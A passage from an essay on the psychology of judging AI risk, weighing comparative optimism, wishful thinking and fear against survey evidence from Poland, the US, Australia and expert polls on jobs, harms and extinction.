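nearly three points below the 20% that people assign to the average person. Everyone in this example is too pessimistic about their own risk, yet the comparison makes them look optimistic.

### Whether wishes play any part

Rare good events can help separate wishful thinking from these statistical effects. Most people will never experience a rare event, so the statistical effects should make people rate their own chances below average whether the event is good or bad. Wishful thinking should make them rate their chances of a good event above average. A table in the *Correction* (2017) to Harris and colleagues' paper shows that participants thought they were more likely than others to own a home but less likely to live past 90. Across five studies that controlled for the statistical effects, Harris and colleagues found no remaining optimism.

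Kruger and Burrus, in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, found much the same pattern but explained it differently. They think people asked to compare themselves with the average person consider their own chances and largely forget about the other person's. In their second study, 101 students compared themselves with the median student, someone with more risk than half the students and less than the other half. The students rated themselves as less likely than the median student to experience rare events, whether good or bad. A few people at very high risk could not explain this result, because no more than half of a group can be below its median.

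Kruger and Burrus also found some evidence for wishful thinking. When 50 students rated themselves and the average student separately on seven-point scales, they rated their own risk of rare bad events 0.77 points lower than the average student's and their chance of common good events 0.85 points higher. They also rated their own chances of rare good events slightly higher (0.19 points), as wishful thinking would predict, whereas the direct comparisons had shown the opposite.

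The same apparent bias can favour people other than oneself. In *The Under– and Overestimation Effects in Comparative Judgments*, Cypryańska and Golec de Zavala (2008) asked some Polish secondary school students to compare their own chances of various events with those of an average student. Others made the same comparison for the next classmate on the register. On a scale from −4 to +4, where negative scores meant less likely than for an average student, rare bad events averaged −0.59 for oneself and −0.63 for the classmate. Few students can have felt strongly protective of a classmate chosen this way. In a second study, students who compared themselves with a friend did not rate rare bad events as less likely for themselves.

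Defenders of research on unrealistic optimism reply that the research doesn't depend on one method. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* distinguishes optimism in individuals from optimism in groups, and mistakes about one's own risk from mistakes about how it compares with other people's. It argues that the statistical criticisms apply mainly to comparisons made by groups. That is a fair defence of the wider field, but it doesn't help much with AI, because nearly all the AI evidence consists of such comparisons. To show that an individual was too optimistic, researchers would need to know how much danger that person was in.

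### Small gaps in Poland

The clearest evidence about AI comes from SWPS University's report *To nie mnie zastapi AI* (roughly, "It's not me AI will replace"). In September and October 2025, the university surveyed a representative sample of 1,029 Polish adults online. Respondents rated how likely AI was to harm the working or private lives of four kinds of people in the coming months or years, on a scale from 0 (completely impossible) to 100 (quite certain).

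| Whose life AI might harm | Average rating compared with "you or those closest to you" |
|---|---|
| An average person in your city | 1.2 points higher |
| An average citizen of your country | 2.4 points higher |
| An average person in the world | 3.7 points higher |

The ratings rose slightly with distance, as comparative optimism predicts. Women rated the risk 4.9 points higher than men did on average, so the respondent's sex made more difference than whether the question was about family or a stranger on another continent. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me*, an English account of the survey, calls the pattern "clear and consistent" but doesn't mention how small the gaps are.

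SWPS University reports the largest gap, 3.72 points, as 0.35 standard deviations, which sounds larger. That implies a standard deviation of only about 10.6 points (3.72 / 0.35), probably because the statistical model had first removed lasting differences between people. Answers on such scales usually vary more. *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse* describes a COVID-19 survey in which estimates of infection risk had a standard deviation of about 25 points. With that much variation, the Polish gap would be only about 0.15 standard deviations. Respondents to the COVID-19 survey rated their own risk of infection at 33 on average and their peers' at 42, a gap more than twice as large as the largest one in Poland.

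The Polish participants used separate ratings on a long scale, so the limits of a −3 to +3 scale can't explain the result. Overestimating a rare risk could explain it, since that produced a gap of nearly three points in the example above. Group size may also matter. In *A group size effect on personal risk judgments*, students read lists of heart attack risk factors for employees at fictional companies, then judged the typical employee's risk. They rated it higher at companies with more employees, even though their own risk was not involved. The Polish questions went from a city to a country to the whole world, so the increasing group size could have raised the ratings at each step.

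On the other hand, the first Polish question may have hidden some optimism. It covered harm to "you or those closest to you", and harm to any one of several people is more likely than harm to one. If five people each had an independent 10% risk, the chance of AI harming at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. Anyone who took the question literally should therefore have given a higher answer for their own circle than for one average stranger. Most people probably just thought about how safe their family seemed, but the wording makes it hard to estimate the true gap between the risk people see for themselves and the risk they see for others.

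### Worry about society and worry about oneself

The difference was more striking in Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey. Before rating specific dangers, participants said how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Travis M. reports that 43% were more concerned about society, 54% were equally concerned about both, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Concern about society averaged 0.52 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5. Random answers would have produced differences in both directions, so people treated these as different questions.

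But a person can be more concerned about society than about herself without believing that she is safer than anyone else. Suppose she thinks AI has a 10% chance of ruining her career, and the same chance of ruining anyone else's. In a country of 300 million people, that could mean tens of millions of ruined careers, and she can reasonably worry more about that than about her own. Society can also suffer harms that don't fall on particular people. Participants in the same survey were most concerned about AI misinformation, and someone can fear what false videos will do to elections without expecting to lose anything herself.

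The Polish survey mostly avoids this problem because it asked about an average person's life. Its largest gap was less than 4% of the scale, compared with about 10% in Clearer Thinking's survey. The two surveys took place in different countries, and one measured probability while the other measured concern. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the extra worry about society does not come from comparative optimism. In Second Raven's interviews, people who mentioned society saw more drawbacks in AI, which also fits this explanation.

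An experiment on pronouns may point the same way. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) links "we", rather than "I", to a stronger perception of AI as a threat, and proposes an expanded scope as the explanation. Presumably "we" brings to mind a larger group, and therefore more ways AI could do damage. If so, part of the gap between perceived risk to oneself and to society may depend on which harms a question makes people consider. But "we" includes the speaker, so the result is not evidence that people believe they are safer than others.

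### Own job, everyone's jobs

Polls about work show the largest gaps. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Among workers, 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar respondents also expected fewer opportunities, so the gap isn't due to the first figure including people without jobs. Gallup's surveys show a similar gap. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, but in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), 27% of workers worry about technology making their own jobs obsolete.

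| Poll | Expect AI to reduce jobs | Workers worried about their own job |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 2025 | 56% | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University, 2026 | 70% | 30% |
| Gallup, 2025 | 73% | 20% |
| Gallup, 2026 | 79% | 27% |

Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac University, commented that people find it easier to foresee a worse job market than to imagine losing out themselves. That may be true, but the percentages would look much the same if nobody were biased. Suppose everyone knows that AI will eliminate one job in ten. All workers should then expect fewer jobs, but if each put their own risk at 10%, most might reasonably say that they were "not so concerned". The two questions are about different events, so subtracting one percentage from the other does not measure optimism.

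A fairer pair of questions would be "What percentage of workers will lose their jobs to AI in the next ten years?" and "What is the chance that you will be one of them?" In a representative sample of workers, the average answers to the two questions should roughly match, although people who overestimate the overall percentage could still produce a small gap.

Workers can evidently become more worried about their own jobs. The share who worry rose by nine points in a year in Quinnipiac University's polls and by seven in Gallup's. Worry is also much more common when the question covers other people in the household. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026, described by Konduparty in The American Bazaar, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or another household member out of work. Young adults also seem to see themselves as at risk, since Pew Research Center found that people under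 30 are the most likely to expect AI to be bad both for society and for themselves.

Some workers worry more about the country and others more about their own position. *What is Work For?* (2026) sorts 6,224 people into four groups by what they value in work. Those with a mainly transactional attitude to work saw the greatest threat to society, while those motivated by community or status were more concerned about their own jobs. If everyone simply rated the threat to themselves a little lower than the threat to society, the same group should have scored highest on both measures. However, the measure of personal threat also covers conditions in a person's industry, not only their own job.

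### Better information or a comforting belief

People know more about their own jobs than about other people's, which could make them feel safer from AI even without wishful thinking. A nurse knows how much of her day she spends lifting patients and calming relatives, but may picture an accountant's day as nothing but spreadsheets. The accountant may have an equally simple picture of nursing. Both would then overestimate how exposed the other's job is to AI.

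If knowledge of one's own job caused the Polish gap, retired people should have shown a smaller gap. The sample included 533 working people and 298 people on retirement or disability pensions, and SWPS University found no evidence that the pattern depended on employment status. That counts somewhat against the explanation, but the gaps are so small that the survey could easily have missed a difference between the groups. The questions also covered private life and close relatives, so pensioners could draw on personal knowledge too.

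Comparing people with others in the same trade is a better test, because they know what their colleagues do. *Other People's Problems*, a presentation to American sociologists in August 2026, surveyed people in the music industry about the threat of AI to their own and others' jobs, and undergraduates about the threat to their own and others' academic skills. The researchers expected participants to rate their own risks as significantly lower, a tendency they proposed calling "comparative AI optimism". Preliminary results supported this, but the researchers were still collecting data. Even a clear gap among colleagues could partly reflect real differences in risk, since a session guitarist and a famous singer don't face the same competition from generated music.

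News coverage could also produce a gap, because most people learn about AI layoffs and faked videos from reports about strangers but judge their own risk from a daily life in which little may have gone wrong. This could explain why Polish respondents rated the risk higher for more distant people, but so could comparative optimism, which earlier research found to be larger when people compared themselves with someone more distant. *The Influence of Communication on College Students’ Self–Other Risk Perceptions of COVID-19* describes several such results.

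Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people about a particular colleague as well as themselves and the average worker. If people rate the colleague as just as safe as themselves, knowledge of a concrete case is the more likely cause. Feeling safer than a colleague with the same duties and employer would be better evidence of a comforting belief. In the Polish school study, students gave a classmate the same advantage they gave themselves, but no one seems to have tried this comparison with AI.

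### Why extinction is a special case

Harris and Hahn's objection depends on some people being in more danger than others, but extinction would kill everyone. If there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next ten years, each person's chance of dying that way is also 10%, unless something else kills them first. A 95-year-old could therefore rate their own risk as lower than average, but neither of two healthy 30-year-olds could consistently claim to be safer than the other.

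Extinction is therefore a cleaner test than jobs, because a gap between the risk people see for themselves and the risk they see for others would be a real inconsistency. A survey could ask for the chance that AI will kill every human within ten years, and for the chance that the respondent will die in such a catastrophe. The surveys described above did not ask this. The wording "every human" would be important, because people could have sensible reasons to expect to survive a smaller disaster. Permanent disempowerment, the other outcome that p(doom) covers, would be a less clean test for a similar reason, since someone might imagine living comfortably in a world that machines run.

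Any gap between the risk people see for themselves and the risk they see for others would probably be small. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* reports that earlier research found less comparative optimism about events outside personal control. The COVID-19 survey fits this pattern. People thought they were less likely than their peers to catch the virus, which they could partly avoid, but gave almost the same risk of death after infection for themselves (11.3) as for their peers (11.4).

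People may judge the risk of extinction unrealistically even if they rate their own risk the same as everyone else's. Someone who cannot bear the thought of extinction may put the chance at zero for herself and for everyone else. Because her two answers match, a test of comparative optimism would not detect the bias.

### Whether feeling safer reduces support for regulation

SWPS University suggests that people who see AI mainly as a problem for others may be less willing to prepare for it or to support retraining programmes and regulation, because the costs are immediate and the benefits seem to go to someone else. Its report doesn't test this. It compares ratings by age, sex, education and employment, but not by support for regulation.

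Research on health and safety offers some support for the argument about personal preparation. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite studies in which people who thought they were at less risk than their peers were less likely to use contraception or get a flu vaccination. In experiments, drivers told they had an above-average risk of causing an accident were more likely to say they would wear seat belts and drive more slowly. But the link may be weak in practice. A study of the early pandemic found, as its title puts it, that *Motivational factors were more important than perceived risk or optimism* in whether people followed infection control measures.

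Regulation also differs from a seat belt because it protects other people too. Someone who feels safe in their own job may support a law because they worry about their children or neighbours. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 74% of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives. So at least 19% of adults thought the government was not doing enough but did not expect AI to do more harm than good in their own lives.

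The poll doesn't show whether those people would want regulation more strongly if they felt threatened themselves. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people about the risk to themselves, the risk to others and their support for particular laws. They could then compare people who see the same risk to others but different risks to themselves. If support for regulation were no lower among those who feel safe, comparative optimism would matter little for AI policy, even if it made people slower to prepare their own careers for AI.

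## Wishful thinking about how AI will turn out for society

People may also underestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe because they want AI to go well for society. Suppose a woman puts the chance at 5%. If hope lowered her answer, she would have given a higher one, say 15%, with the same information but no stake in the outcome. A low answer alone doesn't show wishful thinking, because she may know little about AI or have heard a convincing argument that it is safe.

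If people who like AI also expect good things from it, that doesn't prove they are thinking wishfully. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, give an example from the 1932 US presidential election. Before the vote, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain these forecasts, but some voters may have preferred the candidate who seemed likely to win, or based both their preference and their forecast on what they knew about him. Similarly, someone who has seen good evidence that engineers can control AI has a reason both to like it and to expect it to turn out well. To test for wishful thinking, researchers have to change how much people want an outcome, keep the evidence the same, and see whether their expectations change.

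### What happens when researchers change the wish

In a 1951 experiment, children drew from packs of cards after learning how many of the cards in each pack were picture cards. Drawing a picture card sometimes won them a point and sometimes lost them one. When only one card in ten was a picture card, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Undergraduates later showed a much smaller difference. Across all the packs, they expected a picture card 61% of the time when it would win points and 48% of the time when it would lose them.

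Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of such experiments and found that the effect of a wish depended on how people had to answer.

| Event | Type of answer | Samples | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of chance | Prediction of what will happen | 12 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| Game of chance | Probability or confidence | 9 | 0.01 standard deviations |
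| Contest or other realistic event | Probability | 5 | 0.20 standard deviations |

If 50% of a group predicted an outcome they didn't want, odds 2.26 times as high would mean that about 69% predicted it when they wanted it. Yet wishes had almost no effect on the probabilities people gave for the same kind of game. One explanation is that people who know half the cards are marked simply answer "50%". People's hopes may therefore affect their answers more when a poll asks whether AI will do more good than harm than when it asks for a probability.

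Nobody knows the true proportions for AI, so the results for realistic events are probably the better guide, and these were mixed. In two dart-throwing contests, people rated their own player's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team did. In a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about a teammate on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones, so there was no overall bias towards the result they wanted.

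An effect of 0.20 standard deviations would lower p(doom) estimates only modestly. If people's answers had a hypothetical standard deviation of 25 percentage points, wanting a good outcome would lower the average by about five points. That is less than half the gap between the average and the median in AI Impacts' poll.

Wishful thinking could be stronger about extinction than about darts. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain it when they know that events will prove them right or wrong. A respondent who dismisses a catastrophe in 2090 has little reason to fear embarrassment. Anxiety may also strengthen wishful thinking. *Making the future too bright* (2024) describes a study led by the University of Amsterdam in which people became more over-optimistic as a situation made them more anxious. Participants earned money for correctly identifying patterns, some of which could lead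 to an electric shock or a financial loss. But the threat of a shock within minutes probably causes more anxiety than a survey question about the distant future.

Wanting an outcome can also be a good reason to expect it. Krizan and Windschitl left out events that participants could influence, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and so have a better chance. If enough voters want AI to be safe, they may get laws that make it safer. Someone who expects safer AI for this reason may be wrong about politics without engaging in wishful thinking.

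### Whether people learn more from good news

Tali Sharot and colleagues have argued that hope also affects how people learn. In their usual experiment, participants estimate their own chances of experiencing 80 bad events, such as robbery. They then see how common each event is and estimate their chances again. On average, they change their estimates more when an event is less common than they thought. If people treated news about AI this way, even balanced coverage would gradually make them more optimistic.

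Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) replied in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that people's apparent tendency to learn more from good news than from bad is a statistical artefact. They found no such tendency in five experiments of their own, and concluded that nobody yet had a robust test for it.

One problem is deciding what counts as good news. Suppose a man puts his own risk of robbery at 10% and the average person's at 40%, and then learns that the average is 30%. The usual method counts this as bad news because 30% is higher than his own estimate. But the average is lower than he thought, so his own risk should fall too. If he still believes that he is safer than average to the same degree, Bayes' rule gives

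new odds = (30/70) × (10/90) / (40/60) ≈ 0.07,

or a risk of about 7%. He has reasoned correctly, but the researchers would record that he failed to accept bad news.

Rare events cause another problem. If the true figure is 20%, someone who guessed 60% and moves halfway towards it changes by 20 points, while someone who guessed 10% and moves halfway changes by only five. Good news then seems to have four times the effect of bad news, although both people gave the true figure the same weight.

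Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that few cases are misclassified in this way and that the bias remains after reclassifying them. They argued that Shah and colleagues had used too many rare events. Their new experiment used everyday events that might happen in the coming month, with true frequencies centred on 50%. They found optimistic learning about both pleasant and unpleasant events. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* also found the bias. Its 27 participants changed their estimates about one point more after good news than after bad, whereas under Bayes' rule they would have changed them about one point less.

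The critics then tested events that people feel neutral about. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported the supposedly optimistic pattern there too, which hope could not explain. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, did not find it when they asked 100 people about events such as buying laundry detergent. They also argued that the critics' own data did not support the claim, but this seems too strong. Of the four analyses they listed of the critics' pooled data, one clearly showed the pattern (p = 0.001), and the other three narrowly missed the usual cut-off of 0.05, with p-values of 0.06 or 0.07.

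This dispute matters less for AI's effects on society because it concerns people's views of their own futures. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, found that people's earlier beliefs could explain why they learned unevenly about risks to the population, but their learning about their own risks still looked optimistic. This finding, from the main defenders of the bias, is evidence against applying it to a risk that society shares.

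Research on climate change supports the same conclusion. In the first study of *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, 43% of participants gave more weight to good news and 48% gave more weight to bad news, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the American experiment with mock articles about AI, bad news changed people's views roughly twice as much as good news did.

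### The closest studies of AI

Nobody seems to have changed how much people want a particular AI outcome and then asked how likely they think it is. Experiments by Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner come closest. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, people underestimated AI partly because they misjudged how quickly repeated growth adds up. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, but someone who expects it to keep growing by 1 each year would predict only 11. This mistake can make powerful AI seem far away even to people who aren't hoping it is.

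Meikle and Bonner also found that people rejected unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. That looks more like wishful thinking, since poor arithmetic alone would not lead people to reject a conclusion because it was unpleasant. But people could honestly doubt that growth will continue, or that a rising score means machines will surpass people. A stronger test would include a pleasant conclusion that followed equally well from the same growth rate. If people accepted it but rejected the unpleasant one, honest doubts about growth would be a poor explanation.

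*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two preregistered experiments in Germany. In all three policy areas studied, people's attitudes to AI caused substantial motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards the conclusions they favoured. Krizan and Windschitl treat wishful thinking about the future as one kind of motivated reasoning, but evidence of motivated reasoning in general doesn't establish wishful thinking, because someone may misread a report about AI in government and still give an unbiased forecast of catastrophe. Motivated reasoning can also lead people who dislike AI to conclude that it works badly.

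Some psychologists have tried to measure hopefulness about AI as a trait. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) studied "AI pessimism aversion", an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its dangers, in an international sample of 543 people. The measure overlapped strongly with single questions about how positive and negative people felt about AI, so it may mostly measure how much someone likes AI. To show that high scorers neglect the dangers, researchers would need to check which dangers those people know about, or whether they ignore warnings that others accept.

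People who felt in control of their own lives tended to view AI more positively, and pessimism aversion statistically accounted for part of this link. Perhaps they assume that humanity will control AI too. The researchers had expected people who dislike risk to score lower on pessimism aversion, but dislike of risk was largely unrelated to these scores, which is a little surprising if the scale measures a willingness to overlook danger.

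Optimism about AI can also come from a broader belief in progress. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study across many countries, found that belief in the benefits of science and technology was the strongest predictor of favourable views of AI. Someone may hold this belief because it is comforting, or because vaccines and electricity have done more good than harm. The second reason rests on evidence, though past technologies may be a poor guide to a machine that can act on its own.

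### A hopeful sample in a worried country

In June 2023, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 Americans through Prolific for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. One group first talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. Most participants disagreed with statements of extreme fear, such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and were somewhat more inclined to agree with favourable statements. The researchers concluded that the public is generally positive about AI.

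That seems to conflict with Pew Research Center's poll two months later, in which 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. One likely reason is that everyone in the earlier sample was between 18 and 65 and took surveys online for money, so they may have been more comfortable with technology than the general public. The questions also differed. Someone can be more concerned than excited and still reject the statement that AI is "very bad".

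There may be no conflict on extinction itself. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that only 22% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. The comparison is loose, though, because the study uses the term "p(doom)" but measured agreement with statements, not probabilities.

Participants who were lonelier or scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as anxiety, had less favourable views of AI. Those with better social health were more positive. Temperament may therefore affect people's answers, but these findings don't show whether cheerful people underestimate the danger or anxious people overestimate it.

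### How hope could survive among people who dislike AI

Wishful thinking could still lower people's estimates of AI risk, even though most Americans are negative about AI and most say they are concerned that it could threaten human survival. Those answers rule out only a hope so strong that people can't admit the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may sound gloomy, but her answer is still wishful if she would have said 30% without a stake in the outcome.

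People who dislike AI also have hopes about it. A translator who resents AI may hope that it is a passing fad, and so underestimate how capable it will become. Her resentment could therefore make her too optimistic about the chance of a catastrophe. Hope could lead people to several reassuring beliefs, but people can also hold each of them honestly.

| Reassuring belief | An honest reason for it | A result that would suggest hope |
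|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is far away | Misjudging exponential growth | People expect the same system later if they learn that it would be harmful |
| People will stay in control | Thinking that programmers write all of an AI's rules | Confidence stays the same after people accept that this is wrong |
| Somebody will make AI safe | Air travel became very safe | Trust in safeguards rises when only the possible damage gets worse |

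None of these results would prove wishful thinking. People might expect a harmful system to arrive later because they think companies would delay it. Someone who learns that programmers don't write an AI's rules may have another good reason to expect people to control it, such as being able to switch it off. Wishful thinking becomes a better explanation if people keep finding new reasons for the same reassuring conclusion but do this less often for unpleasant ones.

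### Australians expect safe AI, but do they predict it?

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. "Expect" can mean either "predict" or "demand". If respondents were making a prediction, their answers could be extreme wishful thinking. But they may have been stating a demand, like a parent who tells a teenager "I expect you home by ten" and may still think the teenager will be late.

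The other answers suggest that most Australians were demanding aviation-level safety rather than predicting it. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% worried more that the government would regulate too little than too much. Since 94% expected aviation-level safety, at least 68% must have expected it while worrying about weak regulation (94 + 74 − 100). If they were predicting that level of safety, it is unclear who they thought would provide it.

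People give much gloomier answers when asked for predictions. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports an earlier wave of the same survey, in which about one in three thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% saw a risk of extinction from AI within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. Aviation-level safety is incompatible with even a small chance of extinction, so if the 94% were making a prediction, many Australians would be contradicting themselves.

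In Noetel's survey, 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Because the questions gave the probabilities, the answers show how much risk people would accept, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. They suggest that many people don't want AI's benefits enough to risk a catastrophe for them, so wanting those benefits is less likely to make them underestimate the risk. But wanting to avoid a catastrophe could still make it seem less likely.

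### Fear can distort answers too

Estimates of danger can also be too high. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* describes optimism and pessimism as opposite tendencies in judging ambiguous risks. Frightening possibilities are easy to imagine and make good news stories, so people may remember a report about a dangerous AI system much longer than many reports of systems that worked as intended. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment shows that a few headlines about existential risk can raise people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe.

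Some of the alarm about AI comes from AI companies. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls their warnings "doom trolling" and says the companies could simply explain what their products do and what they cost. If companies exaggerate the danger to make their technology seem powerful, people who believe them will give estimates of the risk that are too high. But a warning that benefits a company can still be true.

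Critics of AI fears often point to earlier alarms. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the American think tank CSIS, lists predicted catastrophes that never happened, including a population bomb and peak oil. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the opposite lesson from history in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that people have often minimised or ignored catastrophic risks, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*.

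Both lists can be accurate, because each includes only the cases that support its conclusion. A fair comparison would start with every serious warning from some period and count how many came true. Even that count would be weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because people can only do the counting if every earlier prediction of human extinction has failed, whether the risk was large or small.

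The Amsterdam experiments suggest that anxiety can lead people to see what they would prefer to see, so fear doesn't always make them exaggerate a danger. A frightening news report could therefore raise one reader's estimate of AI risk and prompt another to look for reassurance.

### No agreed risk to compare the answers with

To say that someone's estimate is too low, you need to know what it should be. Noetel reports that forecasters with good records put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%, while estimates from AI researchers and company heads range from 2% to 25%. A member of the public who says 10% is too pessimistic by a factor of five if the right answer is 2%, but too optimistic if it is 25%.

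Waiting won't completely settle whether a forecast was reasonable. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, a forecast of 10% could still have been reasonable, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Researchers can check weather forecasters by looking at hundreds of days on which they predicted a 10% chance of rain, but they can't check forecasts of human extinction this way.

Without an objective standard of reality, researchers can easily mistake a difference in outlook for a difference in accuracy. *Depressive realism*, a meta-analysis of studies on whether depressed people see the world more accurately than others, found an average effect of 0.15 standard deviations in studies without such a standard, but only 0.03 in studies that had one.

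An experiment avoids part of this problem by giving two groups the same evidence but only one of them a reason to want an outcome. If their estimates differ, the wish had an effect, even if nobody knows the true probability. But the difference can't show that the public's overall estimate of AI risk is too low, because hope might lower the average by five points while alarming news raises it by ten.

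### A motive is not a refutation

People on both sides of the AI debate explain their opponents' beliefs by what those opponents gain from holding them. CSIS writes of those who warn about extinction, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not", and then asks why they say it. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, argues that some well-informed people have incentives to predict disaster. Someone worried about AI might equally say that its defenders are in denial.

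Wishful thinking can explain why someone holds a belief without showing that the belief is false. A man who hopes a lump is harmless has a motive to believe it is, but most doctors would examine the lump before telling him he is wrong. Similarly, to refute someone who thinks AI will remain controllable, a critic has to explain why control would fail.

Motives affect how much weight a person's opinion deserves. If the head of a company would call its AI safe whether or not it was, his saying so is not evidence either way. The same applies to an activist who would warn of disaster whatever the evidence. Their arguments need to be assessed separately, because an argument's quality does not depend on who makes it.

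### Why experts may be more optimistic

In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, academic AI experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, adds that expected benefits influenced the experts' overall judgments about three times as strongly as risks did, while the public gave risks more weight. Neither weighting need be an error, since people can agree about what AI will do but disagree about how much its harms matter.

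The experts may be more optimistic because they know more. Their ratings varied widely between developments, while the public expressed a similar level of concern about nearly all of them. That suggests the experts considered the statements more carefully, but not that their overall optimism is justified. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, experts who knew about scalable oversight were less likely to think people could always switch AI off. People may be reassured by knowing how to build a system, but not by knowing the research on its dangers.

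Experts also choose their field. Someone who thinks at 20 that AI will benefit humanity is probably more likely to spend a career on it than someone who thinks it will be a disaster. Experts would then be more optimistic than the public even if their training had taught them nothing about the risks. (The opposite can happen in AI safety, which attracts people who are already worried.)

Getting more experts to reply to surveys can't remove this kind of selection. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and checked whether some groups were more likely to take part. That helps show whether the sample represents AI researchers, but not whether optimistic people are more likely to become AI researchers. To find that out, researchers would have to survey students before they chose a subject and again after several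 years of training.

Experts may also have something to gain from optimism, since their jobs, grants and reputations often depend on AI's success. Krizan and Windschitl note that researchers have found a link between preferences and expectations even among professional investment managers, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent it. But academics can also win attention and funding by warning about AI, so self-interest doesn't push every expert towards optimism.
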